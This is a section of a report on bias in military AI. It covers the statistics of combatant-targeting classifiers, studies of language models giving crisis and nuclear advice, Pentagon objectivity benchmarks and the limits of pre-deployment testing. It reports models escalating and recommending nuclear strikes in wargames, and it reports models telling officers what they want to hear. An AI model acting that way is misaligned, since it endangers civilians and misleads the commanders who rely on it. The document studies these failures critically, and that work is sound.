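Staff can sometimes recalibrate a tool for a new place without new labels, using an estimate of the share of adults there who are combatants (the base rate). If a tool flags 90% of combatants and 5% of civilians, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Where one adult in five is a combatant, the odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of 82%. Where one in fifty is, they rise from 1:49 to 18:49, a probability of 27%. The correction requires an accurate estimate of the base rate and assumes that both error rates stay the same in the new place.

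Staff can also set a separate threshold for each group. This requires no retraining and can match the groups' false positive rates almost exactly on the data at hand, but raising a group's threshold to flag fewer civilians also means missing more combatants. The tool in the invented district wrongly flags nearly 23% of minority civilians and 3% of majority civilians, so staff could require a higher score before it flags a member of the minority. Suppose that the scores of minority combatants and minority civilians follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold enough to lower the minority's false positive rate to 3% would then reduce the share of minority combatants detected from 90% to about 56%.

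Separate thresholds require staff to know each person's group when they use the system, and to treat people with the same score differently because of it, which may look like discrimination. SIPRI, drawing on human rights law, counts a distinction as arbitrary if it disadvantages people in a comparable situation because of a trait such as race or sex, without an objective and reasonable justification. A stricter threshold for the minority would probably pass this test, since the score is weaker evidence against them. A looser threshold that exposed one community's civilians to more false flags would be much harder to defend.

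Finally, the software can abstain, answering only when its score is clearly high or clearly low and referring everyone in between to a person. This usually reduces errors among the remaining answers but gives analysts more work. Abstention fails when a clearly high or low score is wrong, which can easily happen with a group the software has rarely encountered. Bias can also return if overworked analysts treat "uncertain" as "suspicious", so a sensible rule would keep referred people off the list until independent evidence justifies adding them.

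### Why a bank has an easier task

Much of the research on these methods concerns lending, hiring and criminal justice. A bank learns within a few years whether its borrowers repaid, though never whether the applicants it refused would have. Armed forces similarly never learn whether they were right about the people they didn't flag, and they usually learn far less about the people they did flag than a bank learns about its borrowers. An attack may destroy the phone, papers and body that could have identified someone. When an intelligence service does know who the person was, it may keep that secret from the contractor who trains the software.

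Group membership is also hard to determine. A lender can often ask applicants or consult records, but drone video doesn't show a person's religion. Analysts could guess from names, languages or neighbourhoods, but wrong guesses hide part of the bias. In the invented district, suppose analysts record 200 of the 1,000 minority civilians as members of the majority, and 200 majority civilians as members of the minority. If the mistakes are random, the measured gap in false positive rates shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 15.

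Better records would solve that problem, but Street and Bjelogrlic (2024) warn in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that judging a model's fairness correctly is likely to reduce privacy. In a war, a list of who belongs to which minority is dangerous no matter who holds it. Street and Bjelogrlic, who work for NATO's Communications and Information Agency and wrote in a personal capacity, add that many suppliers offer tools for detecting bias in data, but that nobody can guarantee these tools will suit unusual military datasets.

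An opponent also adapts. If fighters discover that prepaid phone cards raise suspicion, they can stop using them, while migrant workers carry on because they have no reason to change. The proxy then flags almost only civilians, so the bias grows even though the software hasn't changed. Separate thresholds create a similar problem, because once fighters learn that one community needs a higher score to be flagged, they have a reason to borrow phones from its members. Loan applicants game the rules too, but they don't usually study a bank's errors to hide among its other customers.

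### One classifier in two districts

One problem would remain even with perfect records and a passive opponent. Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each, with 200 combatants in district A and 20 in district B. The same classifier is used in both, and in each it catches 90% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians, so by the usual standard it treats the districts identically.

In A it flags 180 combatants and 40 civilians, so its precision is 180/220, or 82%. In B it flags 18 combatants and 49 civilians, so its precision is 18/67, or 27%, and an analyst who acts on a flag there is wrong nearly three times out of four.

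Suppose the force wants a flagged person to be equally likely to be a combatant in A and B (equal precision). If the tool still caught 18 combatants in B, it could wrongly flag only 4 of the 980 civilians there, a false positive rate of about 0.4%. Civilians in A would then be twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged as civilians in B. The table compares this with two ways of reaching equal precision by moving a threshold, again assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

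| | Civilians wrongly flagged in A | Civilians wrongly flagged in B | Combatants missed in A | Combatants missed in B | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 40 (5%) | 49 (5%) | 20 | 2 | 82% | 27% |
| More accurate tool in B | 40 (5%) | 4 (0.4%) | 20 | 2 | 82% | 82% |
| Stricter threshold in B | 40 (5%) | 2 (0.2%) | 20 | 9 | 82% | 82% |
| Looser threshold in A | 544 (68%) | 49 (5%) | 0 | 2 | 27% | 27% |

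The last row equalizes precision by flagging most of A's civilians, which makes flags in A as unreliable as those in B. This absurd result shows that equality alone is a poor goal. The stricter threshold in B is more realistic, but it leaves nearly half of that district's combatants undetected.

The tradeoff is less severe if the tool can abstain. In B, it could flag only the people above the stricter threshold and refer those between the two thresholds to analysts. It would then flag about 11 combatants and 2 civilians. Analysts would receive another 54 files, 7 of them on combatants, and would have to identify those 7 by other means.

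### The general result

The conflict between the two kinds of equality doesn't depend on these figures. Chouldechova derives it from a simple identity. With p as the base rate, f as the false positive rate, v as precision and m as the false negative rate,

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

Detected combatants make up p × (1 − m) of the population, and for every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the population, and dividing that by the civilian share, 1 − p, gives f. If two groups have the same v and m but a different p, they must therefore have a different f. The ratio p/(1 − p) is 0.25 in district A and about 0.02 in district B, which accounts for the twelvefold difference in risk.

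Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The supplier, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart the two kinds of equality can't coexist. If precision and detection are equal, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap between A and B is much larger because combatants are far more unevenly spread than reoffenders were in Broward County.

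Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result for scores, before anybody sets a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, for civilians to have the same average score in both groups, and for combatants to have the same average score in both groups. (Their own examples are defendants, patients and internet users.) Call the average civilian score x and the average combatant score y. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of combatants in it, so in each group

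(1 − p) × x + p × y = p.

For district A this gives x = 0.25 × (1 − y), and for B it gives x ≈ 0.02 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning every combatant scores 1 and every civilian scores 0. This is why the theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

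The proof's assumptions are mild. It covers two groups, but the definitions extend easily to more. It also assumes that the scorer already knows how likely people with any given set of recorded features are to be combatants, which is more than a real developer would know. The conflict arises even then, so better learning methods can't remove it. Chouldechova's identity assumes even less, because it is only arithmetic on the counts of right and wrong answers. It does allow one extra exception, though no real targeting tool comes near it. A tool that never flagged a civilian could have equal precision and equal error rates in both districts even if it missed some combatants.

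Both results also apply to people. Analysts who rated suspects by hand would face the same conflict, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer or reject unaided human judgement.

Suppliers could misuse the theorem as an excuse. In the district with a majority and a minority, combatants make up about 1% of each group, so the base rates are nearly equal and the theorem doesn't rule out closing the gap between 3% and 23%. That gap exists because the software is worse at judging one group, and better data might well reduce it. Anyone who calls a gap unavoidable should first show from reliable records that the base rates differ.

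### Who should choose?

Where base rates differ, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. International humanitarian law doesn't settle the choice either. The rule that forces must presume civilian status in case of doubt concerns the evidence against one person, so precision is the relevant measure. The duty of constant care covers the whole civilian population, and to a civilian the false positive rate matters more, because it measures the risk that a civilian will be wrongly flagged.

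Equal rates may also be the wrong requirement. The theorem rules them out but allows limits that apply everywhere. A force could require that, in every district, at least 80% of flagged people be combatants and no more than 1% of civilians be wrongly flagged. Under the bell-curve assumption, stricter thresholds would meet both limits in A and B. The tool would then miss about 64 of the 220 combatants instead of 22, and some of those 64 would go on to attack soldiers or residents. Civilians would face fewer false flags but perhaps more rocket attacks. Setting these limits still means choosing who bears which risk, but people can debate that choice openly.

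The supplier may well make this choice by default, because the software comes with a threshold and training objective already set. This is a poor arrangement, since the supplier doesn't command the operation and may know little about the district. The analyst on shift knows more but has little time, and two analysts might set different thresholds without noticing. The commander has the legal duty to take precautions and knows how urgent the threat is. But a commander will probably hear about a missed rocket team within hours and may never hear about a farmer whom the tool wrongly flagged, so commanders are under pressure to accept loose thresholds.

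It would be better for the defence ministry, with its legal advisers, to set the outer limits before a system goes into use. Commanders could then tighten those limits on their own authority but would need recorded approval to loosen them. Because no single threshold suits every operation, the limits should apply to error rates, and the threshold should be free to vary. A government can publish the error rates it tolerates without revealing to an enemy which indicators its software uses. States would also have to say what they think the law requires here, as SIPRI urges.

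The residents of A and B bear most of the risk and have no say. SIPRI suggests including gender and cultural advisers when a system is developed, and warns that diversity efforts can be just for show. Such advisers can point out, for example, that men in the region fire guns at weddings, but they can't consent to a false positive rate on the residents' behalf, which is one more reason to publish the rate.

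### What armed forces have tried

The best-known military effort is the American Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes as a self-evaluation resource for teams at any stage of an AI project. Its main part is a questionnaire for identifying risks, with links to software for dealing with them. Users can filter the questions by role, and Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's responsible AI chief, presented a "Rapid Deployment" version with only the most essential questions. The accompanying *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 open-source tools, which CDAO offers as examples and explicitly doesn't endorse.

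The toolkit can prompt programme managers to ask about bias when they would otherwise not have thought of it. It can't show that a system is acceptable, because CDAO says the questions in its risk guide are not "go/no-go criteria" and the team that answers them is judging its own work. CDAO also states in *Responsible AI* that the Department of Defense deploys no AI that isn't aligned with its ethical principles, but a completed questionnaire with no pass mark is weak evidence for that claim.

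CDAO has also invited outsiders to look for bias. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes a "bias bounty", modelled on the rewards companies offer for finding security flaws. It ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and began with open-source chatbots. It aimed to show how bias might affect military uses. CDAO promised a second round. The bounties' findings don't seem to be public.

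DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025) describes a later exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional patients and did not know which company had made which model. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some demographic. Officials gave few further details, but planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers.

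The 800 findings can't be converted into an error rate without the number of attempts for each model and patient group, so outsiders can't tell which model did worse or for which patients. The exercise also found problems but did not fix them. Its design is still worth copying because the participants had the expertise to recognise a bad answer. An equivalent panel for target nominations would need people who know the district, and even they might not know who was a combatant.

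Within NATO, Street and Bjelogrlic describe a framework that sorts AI projects into risk tiers. The tier determines whether a check on data, performance or fairness is required, recommended or unnecessary, so a low-risk tool for sorting public documents needs less scrutiny than a missile-defence system. If a required check proves infeasible, the team may skip it but must document the reason. For higher tiers, an independent reviewer may repeat the developers' validation. The framework also assigns responsibilities to commanders, model owners and developers, but it doesn't say who should choose between conflicting measures of fairness. Street and Bjelogrlic say that following the process does not guarantee that a team will find every problem.

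NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) announced that the alliance's review board for data and AI had begun drafting an alliance-wide standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. In 2026 McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, found that NATO still had no overarching standard for monitoring whether bias mitigation works. McDermid also describes a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which proposes a way to assess systems against the alliance's six principles. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for data "which does not include unintended bias". No method available to developers can meet this demand, which is stricter than the alliance's own principle that bias should be minimised.

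## What biases do language models bring to military advice?

The methods for reducing bias in a classifier need cases with a known right answer, but when a force asks a large language model for a plan, usually nobody can mark the resulting text right or wrong. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words. In post-training, its developer trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Armed forces already use such models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven software in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

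Suppose a staff officer asks a model how to respond to the rocket fire from the invented district. The model lists a raid, an air strike and a larger air strike. Any bias lies in what the list leaves out, such as a ceasefire offer, and in which option comes first. None of the options is an error in the way that flagging a farmer is, and there is no threshold to adjust. The ceasefire offer might appear if the officer asked again, wrote in another language or mentioned that the general favours talks.

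### Escalation and restraint

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations over 14 days. One model played all eight and chose each nation's daily moves from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model wrote up the consequences for the next day. The researchers tested five models, ran each set-up ten times, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

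All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each chose nuclear strikes in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without post-training chose them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

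Rivera and colleagues suspect that models learn this tendency to escalate from scholarship on international relations, which studies how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, but they did not test the idea. They also gave the nations in the game conflicting goals and had no people play it for comparison. The models they used are long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for its method, which later researchers borrowed.

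*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three GPT models simulate teams facing the same choices. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Where the models did differ, their choices weren't always more aggressive. In the first round, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. Simulated players behaved no differently when described as pacifists than when described as "aggressive sociopaths", which is a serious weakness if military staff want a model to play a dissenter or the enemy.

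*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in longer crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear superpowers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude went at least as far as tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly made a move more extreme to simulate accidents.

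GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects, and 21 games is a small sample. Payne also overstates the comparison with human experts, citing it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people when its results were mixed.

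Models escalate less when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, produced it with the company Scale AI. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its answers.

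Fixed answer options can distort such results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

Both of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and so did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). It told models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language. Because a launch guaranteed victory and was the best move under the rules, the high rate may reflect obedience to the instructions as much as aggression. The same model looks restrained in one experiment, sensitive to deadlines in another and reckless in the third, so none of these rates should be quoted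 as its general tendency to escalate.

The rates will also date quickly, because developers have since released newer flagship models that may behave quite differently. The rates' dependence on the set-up is more likely to last, because researchers have found it in successive generations of models since 2024.

### Which country is asking?

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by CSIS and Scale AI, looked at how advice changes with the country that receives it. It swapped country names in and out of 400 scenarios to produce more than 66,000 questions for seven models. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India.

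Jensen and colleagues' later nuclear benchmark produced nearly the reverse result for the United States. Across its eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10%, the lowest share, when they advised the United States. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models, countries and options differ, but they are evidence against any simple claim that language models are more or less warlike on behalf of the United States.

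Some of the difference may be good advice, since ignoring a country's nuclear policy would make the advice worse without making it fairer. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. When China was in the role, a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned this promise.

Other effects are harder to defend. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models evaluated the same policy text differently when told that a different foreign actor supported it. A model might therefore describe a ceasefire plan more favourably depending on who sponsors it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of countries, before and after post-training. After post-training, six had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The French model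 Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French. A force that buys a foreign model may also get a bias towards the developer's country, although a forced choice between two countries is very different from a military plan.

### The same question asked again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

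Variation in a model's answers matters to a staff that asks only once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to a particular question. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation, while a colleague who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. They could brief the same commander quite differently even though both accurately report what the model produced.

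Language models can give inconsistent advice even with randomness switched off (a temperature of zero). *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five older models to advise on a similar Taiwan crisis in their own words. For most of them, rewording the question at temperature zero, without changing its meaning, could alter the advice more than randomness did at higher temperatures.

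A model's advice can also depend on the language of the prompt, which is a problem for a multinational headquarters. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question. In Touchent's game, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason entirely in English, with no new facts about the crisis, raised the English figure to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, and the rest of the prompt still in English, the figure was 37%. Each percentage is based on only 30 runs of an artificial game, and several other models launched almost every time in every language.

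The model may also agree too readily with whoever is asking. People tend to like answers that support their own view, so training on their ratings can teach a model to give such answers. A colonel who asks why the force should strike tonight would then get a persuasive case for striking tonight. It is still unclear how strong this effect is in military advice. Jensen and colleagues put a local official's opinion into every question on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons. They included no versions without the opinion, so their results can't show whether it changed the answers.

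### Do the remedies work?

Changing the instructions takes almost no effort. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral eight-nation scenario with one small model, Mistral 7B, and tried several simple changes.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing aims against unwanted enemy reactions | 28% |
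| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on ways to de-escalate | 57% |

These effects are large for so little work. But Elbaum and Panter measured only how far the nations escalated, not whether they achieved their aims, so a nation that disarmed on the first day would have scored very well. The last row shows mainly that a model escalates less when asked to think about de-escalation. A commander could presumably prompt it to escalate more just as easily. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per setting are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

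Instructions can also have the opposite effect from what an officer would expect. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulated crisis with and without a list of presidential priorities, which included avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with the list, possibly because protecting American lives ranked higher on it than avoiding escalation.

A more expensive remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as a force's own doctrine. Jensen and colleagues recommended it in 2025 without testing it, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect on crisis advice. Further training can change a model a great deal, as the gap between GPT-4 and its untuned version suggests. It can also introduce leanings, as Bladon and Bent found with post-training, so a force would have to test the tuned model again. A model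 that has learned doctrine well will also reproduce the doctrine's errors.

Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question before the model answers, is cheaper. It should help with facts, such as a missile's range, and it lets an officer check the source. It will probably help less with judgement. The research summary in Elbaum and Panter's experiment comes closest to testing retrieval, and it had the smallest effect of the five changes. In Payne's games, Gemini wrote that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a nuclear strike, but still predicted that the opponent would stop short of one.

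Finally, a staff can put the question to several models, or to one model several times, and take the majority answer. This makes the advice steadier but strengthens any existing leaning. If a model recommends a strike in 60% of its answers, the majority of five independent answers will favour a strike about 68% of the time. An option that appears in 20% of answers, such as a ceasefire, would win a majority only 6% of the time. Using different models helps only if their leanings differ. In the nuclear benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for the same country, North Korea. Showing the officer all the answers seems better than taking a vote, though this too lacks a published test in crisis advice.

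### What would the right answer be?

These percentages measure how much the advice changed, but not whether it improved. A classifier that flags a farmer as a combatant is wrong even if nobody finds out, but no comparable fact settles whether a recommendation to blockade a port was correct. Even if the blockade works, talks might have worked too, and nobody can rerun the crisis to find out. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the gap between North Korea and the United States a bias, because that would require a neutral reference point.

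Bias could be measured by comparing a model's advice with the answers of human experts, but experts disagree with each other, and the comparison would reward a model for sharing their blind spots. The wargame players whom Lamparth and colleagues recruited, for instance, leaned towards an American perspective. A model's advice could also be compared with a country's doctrine, which a ministry may reasonably want it to follow. That would measure conformity to the doctrine, and a rival's ministry could run the same test with its own doctrine and get the opposite result.

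A model's consistency can be tested without knowing the right answer. Repeating a question, shuffling the options or translating the text does not change the facts, so it should not change the advice. Changing the country or adding a deadline, however, might justify different advice. A model can also be consistent and still reckless. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 would score better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on consistency across languages, because it launched nearly every time in all of them.

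Testers can check more of a model's advice by separating out the predictions it usually rests on, since events eventually show whether those were right. Payne compared each model's forecasts with what its opponent did, on a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97. GPT-5.2 also tended to expect too little aggression, which is a measurable bias in the statistical sense. How much risk to accept is still a choice, as it is when setting a classifier's threshold.

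### Measuring "model objectivity"

The Pentagon wants a single standard anyway. In the January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for buying models. The order, quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, says ideological "tuning" interferes with a model's ability to give objectively truthful answers.

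A July 2025 executive order on government purchases of language models comes closest to an official definition. It requires models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, according to a law firm's account of the order (McCarter, 2026). Truth-seeking means prioritizing "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. Because the definition itself uses the word "objectivity", testers cannot learn from it what to measure.

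Part of this demand is reasonable. An officer who asks whether a bridge will carry a tank needs the true answer, whatever the supplier's politics. Testers can check a model's facts and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The worry about hidden tuning is also reasonable, since Bladon and Bent traced models' tendency to favor some countries over others to that stage of training.

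A critic whom R Street quotes accepts the need for accurate facts but asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". The experiments support that objection, since they give no sign that removing a model's tuning would make it objective. The GPT-4 version without post-training was the one that kept choosing nuclear strikes. Hegseth objects only to ideological tuning, but someone has to decide which tuning is ideological. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. Testers might disagree about whether those terms are ideology or a relevant fact about who would die.

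The deadline passed in April 2026, and CDAO does not appear to have published the benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell what they measure or whether any model has failed them. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system to test new models against "mission-specific benchmarks". Such a system would speed up testing, but someone would still have to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer.

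Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating questions that have no correct answer, shuffling the options, varying the country and the wording, and reporting each topic separately. Scale AI, which sells AI to national-security customers, adds that following these practices alone would not show that a model is ready to inform decisions. Combined with scored tests of facts and forecasts, they could support a narrow claim, for example that a model gives the same assessment in English and Korean and that its stated confidence roughly matches its accuracy. They could not show that a recommended level of force is objective. A ministry would do better to set a limit on the risk of escalation, as it could for error rates, and test whether the advice stays within it.

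## What can testing before deployment prove?

A limit on errors is useful only if somebody can check that a system stays within it. Suppose testers give a tool 300 cases with known answers and it gets every one right. The tool may still make mistakes later, because 300 cases are only a sample. The result supports only an upper limit on how often the tool fails.

### Three hundred clean trials

Let p be the chance that the tool fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

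(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a tool completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, which still allows up to ten errors in 1,000 recommendations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If the tool fails once in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

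The 95% describes the test rather than the tool. A tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most about one time in twenty. If a supplier ran a tool with a 1% failure rate on 14 fresh sets of 300 cases, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one pass to show a customer. The limit therefore holds only if testers report every attempt.

Testers also have to recognise failures. Breaking Defense (2025) described an Air Force trial in which AI produced plans faster than people, but with subtle errors, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. If graders notice only half of such errors, finding none in 300 plans supports only the claim that the error rate is below 2%.

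### The same test, group by group

Suppose the 300 cases are all civilians, 240 from a majority and 60 from a minority, and the tool flags none of them. The supplier could report a false positive rate of zero for both groups. But the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.25% for the majority and 5% for the minority. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of majority civilians and 3% of minority civilians, a thirtyfold difference, would pass this test about one time in eight.

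To support a claim that the error rate for a minority group is below 1%, testers need 300 cases from that group with no errors. They can oversample the group to get enough cases, as long as they calculate each group's rate separately. The cases they need also depend on the fairness measure, because the false positive rate is calculated over civilians and precision over the people the tool flagged.

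Supporting a supplier's claim that a system is unbiased across many groups takes many more test cases. With 20 groups, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64%. Being 95% confident in all 20 limits at once takes about 600 error-free cases per group instead of 300, or 12,000 in total. There may not be 600 realistic images of people who use wheelchairs, or of surrendering fighters.

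### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, test conditions match those of use, no opponent tries to cause failures, and the system stays the same, but all of these assumptions can fail in war.

Three hundred frames of drone video, for example, may come from only 30 flights. Frames from one flight share the same light and camera angle, and often show the same vehicle. If the tool gets either all or none of a flight's frames right, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. Errors can also cluster once the tool is in use. A tool with a 1% failure rate might work well for weeks, then make a month's worth of mistakes in one village in one morning because somebody loaded a faulty map.

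### When the place changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the conditions in which people use it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured its effect on software that recognises vehicles in synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images, which a sensor can take through cloud and at night. The software correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in the scenes used for training, but only 22.8% in new scenes.

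The researchers found part of the cause by removing the vehicles from the images. From the background alone, the software was still 75.6% accurate in familiar scenes, but only 6.9% accurate in new ones. It had partly learned which background went with which vehicle. When the researchers removed the background instead, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar surroundings had been misleading the software. Most of the loss in accuracy remained, so the background was not the only problem.

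If testers had used only familiar scenes, they would have measured an error rate of about 3%. If one image in ten then came from a new scene, the overall error rate would be nearly 11%. Adding 30,000 more test images from the familiar scenes would make the estimate for those scenes more precise, but it would not reveal the higher error rate.

Military systems have shown similar drops. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and at less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts presumably also do worse in those conditions. An experimental Air Force program did well at finding a single missile seen at an oblique angle, but was right only about 25% of the time when it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports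 that the program's confidence was 90%, so its users could not have relied on it to warn them of its errors.

Better test data would help. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that most images in one public collection of military vehicles are clear and centred on the vehicle. The researchers added images from operations and field campaigns, with snow, camouflage and small objects. Such additions let a test cover more conditions, but a war may still produce some that nobody thought to include.

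### An opponent who looks for failures

Random testing measures how often a tool fails by chance, but an enemy will search for ways to make it fail. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the tool overlook a vehicle, and one vehicle in 10,000 has it. A test on 300 randomly chosen vehicles has a 97% chance of missing the problem. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, it can put that netting on all its vehicles, and the tool may fail on every one of them although the software has not changed.

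The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned the Air Force that opponents can tamper with training data, the model itself or the scene in front of the sensor. They suggested testing with simulated attacks throughout a system's life. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. But if testers find none, they have no equivalent of the rule of three for putting an upper limit on the chance that an attack will succeed, because a real enemy may have more time or a better idea.

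In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, US Navy officer Courtney (2026) found that American rules do not yet make such attacks a formal stage of model testing. Courtney explains that the Pentagon applies its AI testing manual and its new AI security requirements separately. A system could therefore pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool.

### A guarantee about lists of answers

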